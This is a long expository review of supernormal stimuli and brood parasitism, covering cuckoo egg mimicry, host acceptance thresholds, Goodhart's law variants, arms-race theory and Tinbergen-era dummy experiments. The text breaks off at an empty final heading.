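# Supernormal stimuli and brood parasitism: how precisely evolved proxies are exploited, with and without an exploiter

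## Evolved shortcuts and the two ways they are exploited

A supernormal stimulus is an object that draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural object for which the response evolved. In brood parasitism, one animal, the brood parasite, leaves its young for another species, the host, to raise. Both can lead a bird to misdirect care that would otherwise go to its own young. Small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with grey dappling have preferred to sit on a bright blue, black-spotted plaster dummy so large that they kept sliding off it. A reed warbler will carry insects for weeks to a cuckoo chick that has thrown the warbler's eggs out of the nest.

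The two cases differ in whether selection shaped the deception. An experimenter painted the dummy to fool a songbird, but the dummy did not descend from earlier dummies that had fooled songbirds. Every living cuckoo of a parasitic species descends from cuckoos whose eggs and chicks got past a host, though cuckoos do not plan to deceive. This distinction also matters for AI models, because training them involves no intention to deceive yet retains whatever scores well on an automatic measure.

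### Why animals act on cues

Natural selection favours behaviour that leaves more descendants, but no animal can act on a count of its future descendants. The only cue a warbler has when it settles on a clutch is the presence of objects of a certain size and colour in the nest it built. In its ancestors' nests, such objects were nearly always the bird's own eggs. Birds that sat on them left more young than birds that did not, so the tendency spread. This cue is a proxy, meaning something that an animal (or a training process) acts on in place of the thing that matters. The animal that responds to the cue is the receiver.

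John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that proxies are close to inevitable in any complex system that pursues a goal, which suggests that selection was unlikely to produce a bird that responds to kinship itself. They give three reasons. Senses and brains are finite, so the goal is often impossible to observe directly. No finite system can foresee every circumstance in which it will have to act. And a system that must choose consistently between options has to rank them, which in practice means reducing a lot of information to a single scale. A warbler faces all three limits. It cannot detect the genes inside an egg, its ancestors' nests never contained plaster, and at any moment it must either sit on the eggs or leave.

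Proxies are also layered. John and colleagues describe animals as passing on their genes through simpler tasks, such as finding food, escaping predators and attracting a mate, each of which relies on further proxies. For example, sitting on what is in the nest is a proxy for raising young, which is a proxy for reproduction. A fairly poor proxy can persist in any layer if getting better information would take the animal too much effort.

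An evolutionary trap is a situation in which a formerly reliable cue leads animals into harmful choices after the environment has changed. The term overlaps with "supernormal stimulus", but a supernormal stimulus is defined by the strength of the response, while a trap is defined by the harm that follows from a changed environment. A street lamp that draws insects away from feeding and mating is a trap whether or not it attracts them more strongly than anything in nature did. An oversized dummy egg that an experimenter puts in a nest for an afternoon is a supernormal stimulus but hardly a trap.

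### Two questions that sort the cases

Whether selection has shaped anything to cause the receiver's mistake is a separate question from whether the receiver's species is evolving in response, though writers on these subjects often conflate the two. An exploiter is an organism that gains from the mistake and that selection has shaped to cause it. If the receiver's species also changes in response to the exploiter, and the exploiter changes in response to that, the two species are coevolving, which means that each selects for changes in the other.

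| Case | Has selection shaped anything to cause the mistake? | Is the receiver's species evolving in reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Oversized dummy egg | No | No; too few birds ever meet one |
| Street lamp | No | Possibly, where lamps cost insects enough offspring |
| Deceptive orchid | Yes | Depends on what the mistake costs the insect |
| Cuckoo | Yes | Yes in many hosts, which throw out or desert odd eggs |

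The two middle rows show why both questions are needed. Insects that ignore lamps may leave more young than insects that circle them, and if so, the insects will evolve even though they have no opponent. Manufacturers also change lamps, but they do so for price and brightness, and the insects' responses have no influence on which lamps they make. The orchid is the opposite case. Some orchids imitate a female insect, and a male that tries to mate with the flower carries off its pollen. Selection has clearly shaped the flower, but if the male loses only a few minutes, selection on the insect may be too weak to produce any defence.

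### Goodhart's law

Economists and computer scientists call this type of failure Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described an example in monetary policy in 1975. Its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that this wording covers. They describe a regulator who wants a high value of a goal G but cannot act on G directly, and so keeps only the states of the world in which a measure M reaches a threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this kind of selection breaks the statistical link between M and G.

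The mildest of the four is regressional. If M equals G plus random noise, the states with the highest M score high partly because of the noise, so their G will be lower than M indicates, though still above average. A bird that picks the largest of several natural eggs has probably picked a good one, just not quite as good as its size would indicate.

Extremal Goodhart, which does more harm, occurs when selection on the measure reaches values at which its usual link to the goal no longer holds. The rule may have been too simple from the start, like a straight line fitted to a stretch of curve too short to show the bend. Or the world may work differently past some point, so that even a rule that was exactly right within the familiar range fails outside it. The dummy egg looks like the second case. Suppose that "prefer the larger egg" worked well enough across the sizes that females of the species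 could lay. Beyond that range the only objects are plaster dummies, so the chance of a live chick drops to zero even as size keeps increasing.

Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), compare this to the difference between interpolation, which fills gaps within known data, and extrapolation, which goes beyond them, and add that the change tends to be sharp and come with little warning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between measure and goal. Long tails, in which huge gaps are not especially rare, favour the harmful result. Natural eggs presumably leave only modest gaps between how good an egg looks and how good it is, while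 a painted dummy creates a larger gap than any nest had contained before.

In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them. This variant plays little part in the animal cases.

In adversarial Goodhart, a proxy fails because another agent games it in pursuit of its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant model this with a regulator that pursues a goal G using the measure M = G + X, where X is everything that raises the measure without serving the goal. Another agent has its own goal, A, and selects for high values of A multiplied by X. If X is independent noise that averages zero, this product has no correlation with A across all states. But the regulator keeps only states with high M, where X tends to be high as well, and among those states the product does correlate with A. The agent therefore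 favours cases in which the measure overstates G. For a host bird, G is the benefit of caring for a given chick, and X is whatever makes a chick seem worth feeding when it is not. A cuckoo chick depends entirely on X to be fed.

The model doesn't fit biology perfectly. Its agent makes a selection knowing which measure the regulator will use, whereas cuckoos have no such knowledge, and those whose eggs are rejected by hosts leave no young. The categories can also overlap because, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, an adversary can act by creating extremal effects. A parasite chick that begs beyond the range of any single host chick would be an example of both.

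A greater limitation is that the regulator in these models does not revise its measure once it becomes unreliable, whereas receivers evolve. *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice* (McCoy and Haig, 2020) calls this process the proxy treadmill. Male long-tailed dance flies give food to females and prefer those with swollen abdomens, apparently a sign of developing eggs. Shortly before the flies gather to mate, the females swallow air and inflate pouches on the abdomen, which hides how developed their eggs are. In a related species without pouches, abdomen size still tracks egg development. Receivers can respond by demanding more of the old signal or checking a new one. They rarely drop the old one, because in mate choice an animal that abandons a popular preference will have offspring that others find unattractive. Warblers are less constrained, because a host that stops accepting cuckoo eggs benefits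 straight away, provided it does not throw out its own by mistake.

### Proxy failure as a general account

John and colleagues try to explain all of this with one mechanism, which they call proxy failure. Their main example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid a bounty first for dead rats and then for rat tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people soon noticed live rats without tails in the city, and some residents had begun to breed rats for the income. In the paper's terms, the government was the regulator, fewer rats was the goal, tails were the proxy and the residents were the agents.

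A proxy comes under pressure to fail when two conditions hold. First, the regulator's feedback must depend on the proxy and affect the agents, so that they benefit from producing more of it. Second, the system must be complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal to the same degree. The search for more of the proxy will then eventually find those ways, which often require fewer resources than raising it by serving the goal. The agents need not be clever or even active, because selection among passive variants carries out the same search. This is why the cuckoo can belong to a category that Manheim and Garrabrant described in terms of knowledge.

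Proxies under pressure do not always fail. Some cues are hard to fake because they are causally tied to what they indicate. More importantly for hosts and parasites, John and colleagues hold that selection on the regulator limits how far a proxy can drift. A company goes bankrupt if its internal targets stop tracking profit, and a warbler lineage that raises too many cuckoos leaves too few young of its own.

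The journal published the paper with some twenty commentaries. In one, the social scientist Jakob Kapeller and three co-authors object that proxies often fail without any such feedback. Their example is academic publishing, where profit margins of 20 to 40 per cent reflect monopoly rights, public subsidy and the unpaid work of researchers. Profit is a bad measure of what these firms contribute, and would be even if nobody had tried to maximize it. In their reply, John and colleagues accept the point and distinguish closed proxy failure, in which optimizing for the proxy makes it worse, from open proxy failure, in which the proxy is poor for reasons outside that process.

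This concession means that the original mechanism explains only part of what the broader term now covers. Lamps and dummy eggs are open failures because neither insects' attraction to light nor songbirds' taste in eggs produced them. The reply also counts mimicry as an open failure. When a harmless animal copies the warning colours of a dangerous one, the reply calls it "proxy exploitation", the use of an established proxy by an outside party. By that reasoning a cuckoo's egg would be an open failure too, like a street lamp. That cannot be right, because hosts' decisions determine which cuckoo eggs hatch, and so which egg patterns the next generation of cuckoos will carry. This is feedback through the proxy, even though the cuckoo came from outside. A better test is whether the receiver's response affects which versions of the object persist, as it does for cuckoos and orchids but not for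 lamps and dummies.

### What "precise" means

An exploit can be precise in three senses, which need not go together.

Responses differ in how small a range of objects will trigger them. Male sticklebacks, small fish that defend territories, will attack a wooden float if its underside is red, so many objects could trigger an attack. Some hosts of brood parasites, by contrast, reject any egg that differs noticeably from their own. The acceptance threshold is the degree of mismatch above which a receiver rejects an object, so a host with a low threshold is hard to fool. Fooling a receiver is therefore weak evidence on its own that an exploit is precise, because a crude object can fool a receiver that is undiscriminating enough.

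Mimetic fidelity is how closely a mimic resembles its model. Researchers can measure it by comparing traits such as colour, size or scent, or by recording how the receiver responds, and the two methods can disagree. A cuckoo chick looks little like a young reed warbler, but its begging call resembles that of a whole brood. Only the features that the receiver checks matter, and a human looking at photographs may pick the wrong ones. The two methods give opposite results for supernormal stimuli. An oversized dummy egg is a worse copy of a real egg, but the bird prefers it because it is larger.

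The remaining sense is fit to individuals. Every moth that reaches a lamp meets the same stimulus. In some host species, however, each female's eggs have a consistent colour and pattern, called an egg signature, that differs from those of other females. A female cuckoo lays one type of egg throughout her life, so even an excellent copy of one such host's egg may look foreign in another female's nest.

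## Theory: when an exploit becomes precise

Because a cuckoo cannot adjust her eggs to match a host's, a closer match can evolve only if cuckoos with better-matching eggs have more surviving young. Whether this selection produces a close copy depends largely on how hosts treat poor copies.

### Selection as a search

Suppose a host checks ten features of every egg in its nest. Each feature has two possible values, such as a blue or a white background, and the host accepts an egg only if all ten are right. An object with random features has a (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, chance of passing.

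A less strict host becomes a little more likely to accept a mimic with each extra matching feature. In this model, the mimic starts with five of its ten features wrong. At each try, one randomly chosen feature switches to its other value, and the change persists only if it improves the match. At first, half of all switches help, so the first improvement takes two tries on average. With four features wrong, the chance falls to 4/10 and the average wait rises to two and a half tries. Correcting all five takes an expected 10 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1), or about 23 tries. The last feature alone accounts for ten of those, because only one switch in ten helps by then.

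The reduction in tries disappears if the host again rejects every egg that is not right on all ten features. A mimic with six right then does no better than one with five, so selection does not preserve improvements and the features change at random. Starting from five wrong, single random switches would take about 1,180 tries on average to reach the full match, slightly more than drawing all ten features afresh each time. Even this figure is optimistic, because a lineage whose eggs are all rejected leaves no descendants in which the next change could occur.

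Against most hosts, a partial match seems to bring the partial success that the search needs. Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020), in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*, cite numerous studies in which hosts are more likely to reject a foreign egg the more it differs from their own. This can happen even if each host has a fixed standard, as long as some hosts are stricter than others. An egg with seven features right will then get past the lenient hosts, and an egg with eight will get past a few more.

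At least one host comes close to all-or-nothing checking. In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved eggs between the nests of zitting cisticolas, small warblers, in Zambia. The birds rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs that differed from their own in background colour, spot size or spot darkness. Yet the cuckoo finch, which parasitises these nests, lays eggs that mimic the cisticolas'. This mimicry could evolve without partial success because the three traits combine into only six types of egg. Each type belongs to some of the hosts, so a cuckoo finch egg of any of the six types already suits roughly one nest in six. Strict checking blocks gradual improvement when there are many possible combinations and all the hosts demand the same one.

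The figure of 23 is a number of tries, not generations. A population tests many variants at once, which speeds up the search, but most improvements vanish by chance while they are still rare. Features may also not vary independently, so a gene that enlarges the spots might make the background worse. Daughters must also inherit the improvements. The plenary lecture *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* describes the common cuckoo as apparently divided into genetically distinct strains, called gentes, whose females specialize on different hosts. Some males mate with females from several strains, which suggests that only the mother influences the type of egg her daughters lay. If fathers influenced it too, these matings would keep mixing adaptations for matching different hosts' eggs.

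### Unchecked features and varied hosts

If the host checks only six of the ten features, selection by the host improves only those six. The other four stay as they were, and on average two of them will match by luck. The Jacobin cuckoo's egg may be a poor match because its hosts do not check it. National Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race, or when evolution goes "meh"* describes the egg as white and twice the size of the speckled brown eggs of the bulbuls that raise the cuckoo's young. Bulbuls accept it even though the cuckoo lays in about one in five of their nests.

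A close match does not prove that the host is checking. Greater honeyguides are African brood parasites that lay in dark holes, and their eggs resemble those of their several hosts in size and shape. Spottiswoode (2013), in *A brood parasite selects for its own egg traits*, found that the most common host did not discriminate against eggs of the wrong size and shape. The match was enforced by rival honeyguides, which punctured odd experimental eggs more often than host or control eggs when they came to lay. They have good reason to destroy a rival's egg, because several females often use the same nest and a honeyguide chick kills every other occupant.

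So far, all hosts have accepted the same type of egg. Suppose instead that there are n equally common egg signatures, and each host rejects any egg that does not match its own. A parasite that lays perfect copies of one signature in randomly chosen nests will succeed in 1/n of them. One with imperfect copies will do worse, so 1/n is the maximum. Diversity among the parasites does not raise it, because every egg type has the same chance of matching a random nest. Dixit and colleagues point out that if a share P of all nests contains a parasite's egg, hosts accept one in P/n of all nests. With half the nests parasitized and two signatures, that is a quarter.

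The 1/n ceiling assumes that host signatures are equally common and that parasites lay at random. When one signature is more common than the others, parasites that copy it succeed more often than 1/n, but the hosts that carry it then lose more broods and become rarer, which makes the frequencies more equal again. A cuckoo that could choose nests to match her egg would also exceed the ceiling. With random laying, however, most hosts can spot a foreign egg even when mimicry is what *When perfection isn't enough* calls perfect, meaning that parasite and host eggs show no consistent differences across the population.

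n depends on how freely the traits combine. Ten independent two-valued traits can make 1,024 signatures, but if white eggs always have small dark spots and blue eggs always have large pale ones, there are only two. Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, measured this as entropy, the amount of information a set of traits can carry, and found higher values in hosts of brood parasites. A signature also has to be consistent within each clutch, or the female will not recognize her own eggs. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton was working on this idea over a century ago. Consistency and distinctiveness are hard to combine, and *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* reports that hosts tend to strengthen one or the other.

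### Setting the acceptance threshold

A host's own eggs vary, so a strange-looking egg may be its own. Any acceptance threshold therefore leads to some mistakes. Raising the threshold makes the host accept more parasitic eggs but reject fewer of its own. In 1989 the biologist H. Kern Reeve published a set of models of where the threshold should lie. Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (*The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, 2020) count six, which differ, for example, in whether the animal is guarding a nest or searching for a mate. All of them apply signal detection theory, which engineers developed to pick out signals from noise.

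A simple version shows how the pieces fit together. Let the host look at the oddest egg in its nest and compare it with a template, an inborn or learned picture of its own eggs. The difference is the mismatch, d. In parasitized nests the oddest egg is the parasite's, and its mismatch follows a distribution g(d). In other nests it is one of the host's own, with a distribution f(d) that lies mostly at lower values. P is again the share of nests with a parasite's egg, A is the cost of accepting one, and R is the cost of throwing out an egg of one's own. With a threshold at t, the host's expected loss is

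P × A × (chance that a parasite's egg is below t) + (1 − P) × R × (chance that the host's own oddest egg is above t).

Raising t increases the first term and reduces the second. When larger mismatches point ever more strongly to a parasite, the loss is smallest where

g(t) / f(t) = (1 − P) × R / (P × A).

The left side is the probability of a mismatch of that size for a parasite's egg, divided by its probability for the host's own egg. Suppose that a host loses four chicks by accepting a cuckoo and one by throwing out an egg of its own. If 5 per cent of nests are parasitized, the right side is 4.75, so the host should reject an egg only if its mismatch is at least 4.75 times as likely for a parasite's egg as for the host's own. At 20 per cent the right side falls to 1, and the host should reject many eggs that it should keep at 5 per cent. Hosts should therefore become stricter as parasites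 become more common or more harmful, and more lenient as mistaken rejection loses them more chicks.

The formula also explains why accepting every egg can be a host's best strategy. Suppose the parasitism rate is 5 per cent and the parasites mimic the host's eggs so well that no mismatch is at least 4.75 times as likely in a parasitic egg as in the host's own. Any rejection threshold would then lose the host more than it saves. A host that accepts cuckoo eggs may therefore be at an equilibrium where rejection would not benefit it, or it may not yet have evolved a defence that would. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* contrasts these two explanations, which are hard to tell apart in any single species because both predict that the host will accept cuckoo eggs.

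Scharf and colleagues reviewed 361 papers that cited Reeve's models. Only 45 had derived a hypothesis from them. Of these, 79.5 per cent found what the models predicted, 9.1 per cent found the opposite and the rest had mixed results. This is good support, but over three-quarters of the tests concerned a single model, in which a guard decides whom to admit, and the studies that cite Reeve deal mostly with insects. One prediction that failed was that, in one species of paper wasp, nests with a parasitic wasp would become stricter towards intruders. They instead made more mistakes of both kinds, which a change in threshold cannot explain. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasites may be interfering with recognition itself.

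Birds can change their thresholds within a single breeding attempt. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe an experiment in which great reed warblers, larger relatives of the reed warbler, ejected good imitations of their eggs more often if they had first encountered a poor one. Parasites can also change the costs. Great spotted cuckoos increase R in the formula by destroying the clutches of magpies that have removed a cuckoo's egg, and those magpies are more likely to accept the next cuckoo egg.

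Stricter rejection by hosts selects for closer egg mimicry, which can in turn select for stricter rejection. Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023), in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, modelled the evolution of both sides and found that when hosts learn what their eggs look like, rejection thresholds become narrower and mimicry closer. Hosts can avoid the trade-off between rejecting parasitic eggs and keeping their own if eggs fall into distinct categories. A female whose eggs all belong to one category can reject every other category without losing any of her own, as zitting cisticolas very nearly do.

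Not every host measures mismatch the way the theory assumes. Ruiz-Raya and Soler report that some thrushes reject eggs browner than their own but tolerate eggs that are bluer by the same amount. These hosts have a rejection threshold only on the brown side. A parasite's egg colour can then drift a long way towards blue without being rejected, and if the hosts preferred bluer eggs, selection would push it in that direction.

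### How far exaggeration can go

Parents respond to begging in this one-sided way, since stronger begging generally brings more food. A parasitic chick could therefore gain by begging harder than the chicks it replaces. It also has less reason to hold back, because it usually has no relatives in the nest, whereas a host chick that begs harder may take food from siblings that share its genes. Rivers (2014) gives this difference in relatedness as the reason theory predicts more intense begging from parasites.

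Holen, Sætre and colleagues (2001), in *Parasites and supernormal manipulation*, used game theory to work out how far a parasite can exaggerate a signal before hosts do better by rejecting it. In their model, a more intense signal can draw more care, but each parasite has an optimal intensity beyond which it gains nothing by signalling more strongly. Hosts can accept every signaller, or they can treat high intensity as evidence of a parasite and reject. The only evolutionarily stable combination, meaning a pair of strategies that no rare alternative can displace, is for hosts to accept every signaller and parasites to signal at their optimum. It is stable only if that optimum lies below a threshold, which depends directly on the rate of parasitism. Above the threshold, hosts that reject intense signallers leave more young and spread.

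The logic is easiest to see in a stripped-down version. Let q be the share of ordinary host broods that beg at least as hard as the parasite. A host that abandons any nest with such begging gains B when the nest holds a parasite, because it can breed again, and loses C when the chicks are its own. It does better than an accepting host if

P × B > (1 − P) × q × C.

Suppose B and C are equal. If 1 per cent of nests are parasitized, a parasite is safe as long as at least about 1 per cent of honest broods beg as hard as it does, so it can match the most demanding broods. If 20 per cent are parasitized, it is safe only if at least a quarter of honest broods beg that hard. At 50 per cent, it cannot safely beg harder than the least demanding brood. A parasite can therefore exaggerate its begging when it is rare, but should beg much like host young when it is common.

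No honest brood makes a truly supernormal signal, so q is zero and rejecters should spread however rare the parasites are. That changes if assessing chicks lowers a host's fitness even in nests without a parasite, for example by leaving the parent less time to find food. Call this loss K per nest. When P × B is smaller than K, assessing chicks does the host more harm than good, and the parasite's signal is limited only by the fitness the parasite itself loses by begging. A rare parasite could then exaggerate well beyond anything in the host's own nests.

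The argument treats the rate of parasitism as fixed, although successful exaggeration would produce more parasites and so lower the threshold. It also assumes that some hosts can reject chicks by the strength of their begging. If no host has ever had that ability, a common parasite could exaggerate freely for as long as hosts lacked it, and an observer who saw only that species could not tell this from a stable outcome. A fairer test would compare species or populations with different rates of parasitism. Holen and colleagues considered insect-mimicking orchids as well as cuckoos, and the same prediction applies to the orchids. Exaggeration should make deceptive flowers easier to detect where they are common relative to the females they imitate.

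### Unequal selection in arms races

Acceptance-threshold theory describes the optimum for a host, but a host may evolve towards that optimum more slowly than its parasite evolves to exploit the host. In *Arms races between and within species*, Dawkins and Krebs (1979) called escalating coevolution an "arms race". One reason they give why a side may get ahead is the life-dinner principle. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal, so selection for speed is stronger in rabbits. Brood parasites and their hosts are their example of an asymmetric race between species, in which the two sides evolve different kinds of adaptation.

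The parasite has more to lose in that race. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* explains that defeat usually kills a parasite but only reduces its host's reproduction. Parasites are also often rare, and a host that never meets one gains nothing from a defence. In *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, McLean, Herberstein and Kokko contrast this rare-enemy principle with the life-dinner principle because the two favour opposite sides among predators and prey. The prey has more to lose, but it may seldom meet any one kind of predator. Between a cuckoo and its host, both principles favour the cuckoo.

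Suppose that 5 per cent of nests are parasitized and hosts accept half the cuckoo eggs. A change that raises a cuckoo's acceptance to 60 per cent gives her a fifth more young. If hosts then evolve to bring acceptance back down to 50 per cent, they save a brood in one parasitized nest out of ten, or one nest in 200 overall, a gain of about half a per cent. Selection on the cuckoo is therefore some 40 times stronger than selection on the host. If half of all nests were parasitized, the host's gain would be about 7 per cent, and selection on the cuckoo would be less than three times stronger. A cuckoo that fools more hosts tends to become more common, which strengthens selection against it. Hosts also tend to outnumber their parasites, so more mutations arise among them for selection to act on.

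Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, modelled a host, its own chick and a mimic that each invest effort in getting the outcome they prefer. The probability that the host picks its own chick is the host's effort plus the chick's, divided by the total effort of all three. At the stable point, this probability is 1/(1 + k), where k is the mimic's gain from a mistake divided by the chick's gain from a correct choice. If the mimic stands to gain three times as much as the chick, the host picks the mimic three times out of four.

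The host's own stake does not affect the result, because when the host has more at stake, it invests more and its chick invests less by exactly the same amount. This depends on how the model assumes investment reduces fitness, and on the chick having some effort left to withdraw. The result applies better to cowbirds, American brood parasites whose chicks often grow up beside the host's, than to a cuckoo chick that has already thrown out the host's eggs and has no rival left in the nest. Sheehan and Reeve also note that a parasitic chick is always in such a contest while many hosts never are, so selection favours the mimic even more.

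### Why many mimics stay imperfect

If parasites are under such strong selection, imperfect copies need explaining. *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection* (Kikuchi and Pfennig, 2013) reviews eleven explanations, which do not exclude one another. Most came from work on harmless animals that resemble dangerous ones, such as the many snakes that look roughly like venomous coral snakes. In the table, "model" means the organism the mimic resembles.

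| Explanation | Why the match is imperfect | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Eye of the beholder | Natural receivers do not notice flaws that people see | People and receivers judge similarity differently |
| Constraints | The mimic lacks the genes or development for a better copy | Better copies would leave more young |
| Chase-away | The model evolves away and the mimic lags behind | The model has changed because mimics harmed it |
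| Relaxed selection | Receivers gain too little by telling a good copy from a perfect one | Copies are closer where mimics are relatively common |
| Mimetic breakdown | The mimic lives where its model is rare or absent | Poor mimics do better than good ones there |
| Perceptual exploitation | Receivers prefer something other than the model | Mimics draw a stronger response than models |
| Satyric mimicry | Mixed signals confuse the receiver | Warning signals work better with irrelevant ones added |
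| Multiple models | The mimic is a compromise between several models | In-between forms do better than a copy of any one |
| Multiple predators | Some predators specialize in eating the model | Generalists and specialists select in opposite directions |
| Kin selection | Imprecise mimicry lowers attacks on related mimics | Copies are looser where mimics are common and closely related |
| Character displacement | Close mimics compete with their models | Mimic and model share resources or mating signals |

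Kikuchi and Pfennig conclude that relaxed selection has the most support, but warn that researchers have tested only a few cases thoroughly. Under this hypothesis, selection for a better copy weakens as the mimic nears its model, because receivers increasingly risk mistaking one for the other. In the ten-feature example, the last feature would then take the longest to find and bring the smallest gain. For brood parasites, this is acceptance-threshold theory from the mimic's side. A host that risks losing too many of its own eggs by mistaken rejection will accept a range of imperfect copies, and within that range a better copy gains little.

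Some of the other explanations work differently for cuckoos than for snakes. Kikuchi and Pfennig doubt that models often escape by chase-away, since a coral snake with an unusual pattern would lose the protection of a familiar warning. A host bird instead benefits from laying an unusual egg, because local cuckoos are least likely to match it. Hosts should therefore diverge more readily than venomous snakes do, and a poor cuckoo egg may be a good copy of what hosts laid some generations ago. A cuckoo lineage that uses several hosts could also evolve a compromise between their eggs, as the multiple-models explanation predicts.

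Perceptual exploitation is the explanation closest to a supernormal stimulus. Kikuchi and Pfennig expect it to be rare, because if receivers prefer a stronger signal, the model should usually evolve to provide it. Host chicks may be an exception, since begging harder can lead to the loss of their siblings. Perceptual exploitation and relaxed selection both allow a parasite to differ from its model, but they predict different errors. Under relaxed selection, the parasite's signal may differ from the model's in any direction, and hosts should respond to it no more strongly than to their own young. If the parasite exploits a bias, its signal should differ only in the direction that hosts prefer, and they should respond to it more strongly than to their own young.

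## Laboratory and field tests with exaggerated dummies

Researchers can determine the direction of a receiver's bias without a mimic by making dummies that differ from the natural object in known ways and counting animals' responses to them. The zoologist Niko Tinbergen and his students developed this method from the 1930s onward, mostly with gulls.

### Eggs that are too large

Oystercatchers are shorebirds that usually lay three eggs on open ground. Tinbergen (1951), in *The Study of Instinct*, described tests that offered them an egg of their own size, one the size of a herring gull's and one twice as long as a gull's. They chose the largest most of the time, so the test found no upper limit to the preference. That egg was roughly two and a half times as long as the bird's own, with about fifteen times the volume, and an oystercatcher could not sit on it properly. Oystercatchers also preferred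 a clutch of five eggs to the usual three.

Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, looked for limits more systematically. *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* (Ruwet, 1999) reports that his group at Groningen studied herring gulls for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. The University of Groningen's museum page *Baerends' eggs* puts the number of fake eggs at about two hundred. In a typical test, the researchers placed two dummies on the rim of a nest and noted which one the gull rolled in.

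Delius (1984) summarizes the results in a review of *The Herring Gull and its Egg. Part II*. The dummies ranged from half to twice the length of a normal egg, so the largest had eight times the normal volume. Gulls were more likely to retrieve larger dummies, but they also had a weaker preference for the normal size. From the birds' behaviour, the Groningen group concluded that the largest dummies frightened them. Large size therefore also discouraged retrieval, for a reason that had little to do with recognizing eggs.

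Colour also mattered to the gulls, contrary to the museum page. They preferred green dummies to brown ones, followed by yellow, blue and red, even though brown is closest to the most common background colour of their real eggs. They also favoured lighter backgrounds and darker, smaller and more numerous speckles. Ghirlanda and Enquist report in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that, among plain grey dummies, the gulls consistently chose the lighter of two shades, but white did not reliably beat darker greys.

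These features seemed to contribute additively. The Groningen group combined several of them in a green dummy with dense dark speckles and normal proportions, one and a half times the size of a real egg, and it clearly outperformed real eggs. Dummies painted to imitate real eggs did worse than real eggs, so the exaggeration more than made up for whatever the imitations lacked. Delius complains that the monograph never adequately explains why the imitations did worse.

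### Bills and red patches

Newly hatched herring gulls peck at a red patch near the tip of the parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its end than at a lifelike model of a parent's head. The rod had no head and no yellow, but it exaggerated the redness, the thinness and the number of contrasting edges together, so this result alone is not enough to tell how much each feature mattered.

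Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the preference was an adaptation to the angle from which a chick crouching in the nest first sees the bill. A later thesis, *Pecking response in Lesser Black-backed Gull chicks Larus fuscus*, tested this idea on a closely related species and found little support. The preference may therefore have no function of its own.

The best-known claim from this work is that chicks prefer a red patch to patches of other colours, but *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that Tinbergen's original data favoured black. According to an essay whose abstract Machteld (2013) reposted, his later publications drifted from those data, until they differed considerably on when and how he had done the experiment and what he had found. The essay links this partly to expectancy bias, the tendency to find what one expects. The replication supported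 red, but readers of the later accounts could not have known how weak the original evidence was.

Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna Macrura*, found that chicks pecked more at a red bill tipped with black than at a plain red one. Adults have a plain red bill in the breeding season and a black-tipped one in winter. Chicks beg in summer, so selection had little opportunity to adjust their response to the winter pattern.

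### Fast orange butterflies

The silver-washed fritillary is an orange woodland butterfly with black markings. In experiments that Dietrich Magnus published in German in 1958, wild males chased paper models on a rotating arm. *Butterflies as Signal Receivers* (Freeman 1998) describes the experiments in detail in English. Males preferred strongly saturated orange, with a lesser peak in the blue. They preferred larger models to smaller ones, and shape made no difference. They also preferred faster fluttering, up to the mechanism's limit of 40 cycles a second.

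Magnus then built a device that spun the model about its own axis. Males became more attracted as the speed rose to 50 revolutions a second, but lost interest above that. A fritillary beats its wings only about ten times a second, so the males preferred speeds far beyond any female's wingbeat. Magnus assumed that they lost interest when the flicker became too fast for their eyes to resolve and the model turned into a steady blur. If he was right, the preference was limited only by the male's eyesight. Skippers, another family of butterflies, kept coming at much higher speeds, and many died by colliding with the apparatus.

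Popular accounts have changed some of these details. Learn Butterflies' *Adult : Mate Location and Courtship* describes the ideal model as plain orange, up to four times the size of the male and fluttering at about 120 cycles a second. The higher rate may be partly due to a different way of counting, because a spinning model can flash its colour more than once per turn. According to Freeman, though, plain orange models did not significantly outperform models with the normal black markings. Only extra black made a difference, and it made the models less attractive.

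In her own tests, in a wood near Winchester in 1997, Freeman found a supernormal stimulus that no experimenter had exaggerated. She pinned out a dead male and a dead female half a metre apart and recorded which one passing wild males approached. Of 32 approaches, 24 were to the male. Measurements of reflected light showed that the wings of both sexes had the same orange hue, but that it was more saturated in males. The wild males usually corrected their mistake before landing. They landed after only 4 of the 24 approaches to a male but after 6 of the 8 approaches to a female, probably because they could smell her at close range.

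In a second test, Freeman paired an ordinary orange female with a female of a rarer greenish form. The orange females received 25 approaches and the greenish ones 8, but 7 of those 8 went to a single specimen, which she suspected of carrying an unusual amount of scent. Without the trials using this specimen, the count was 22 to 1. A small set of dummies or specimens can therefore mislead, because one may differ in a feature the experimenter is not examining.

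### Why exaggeration works

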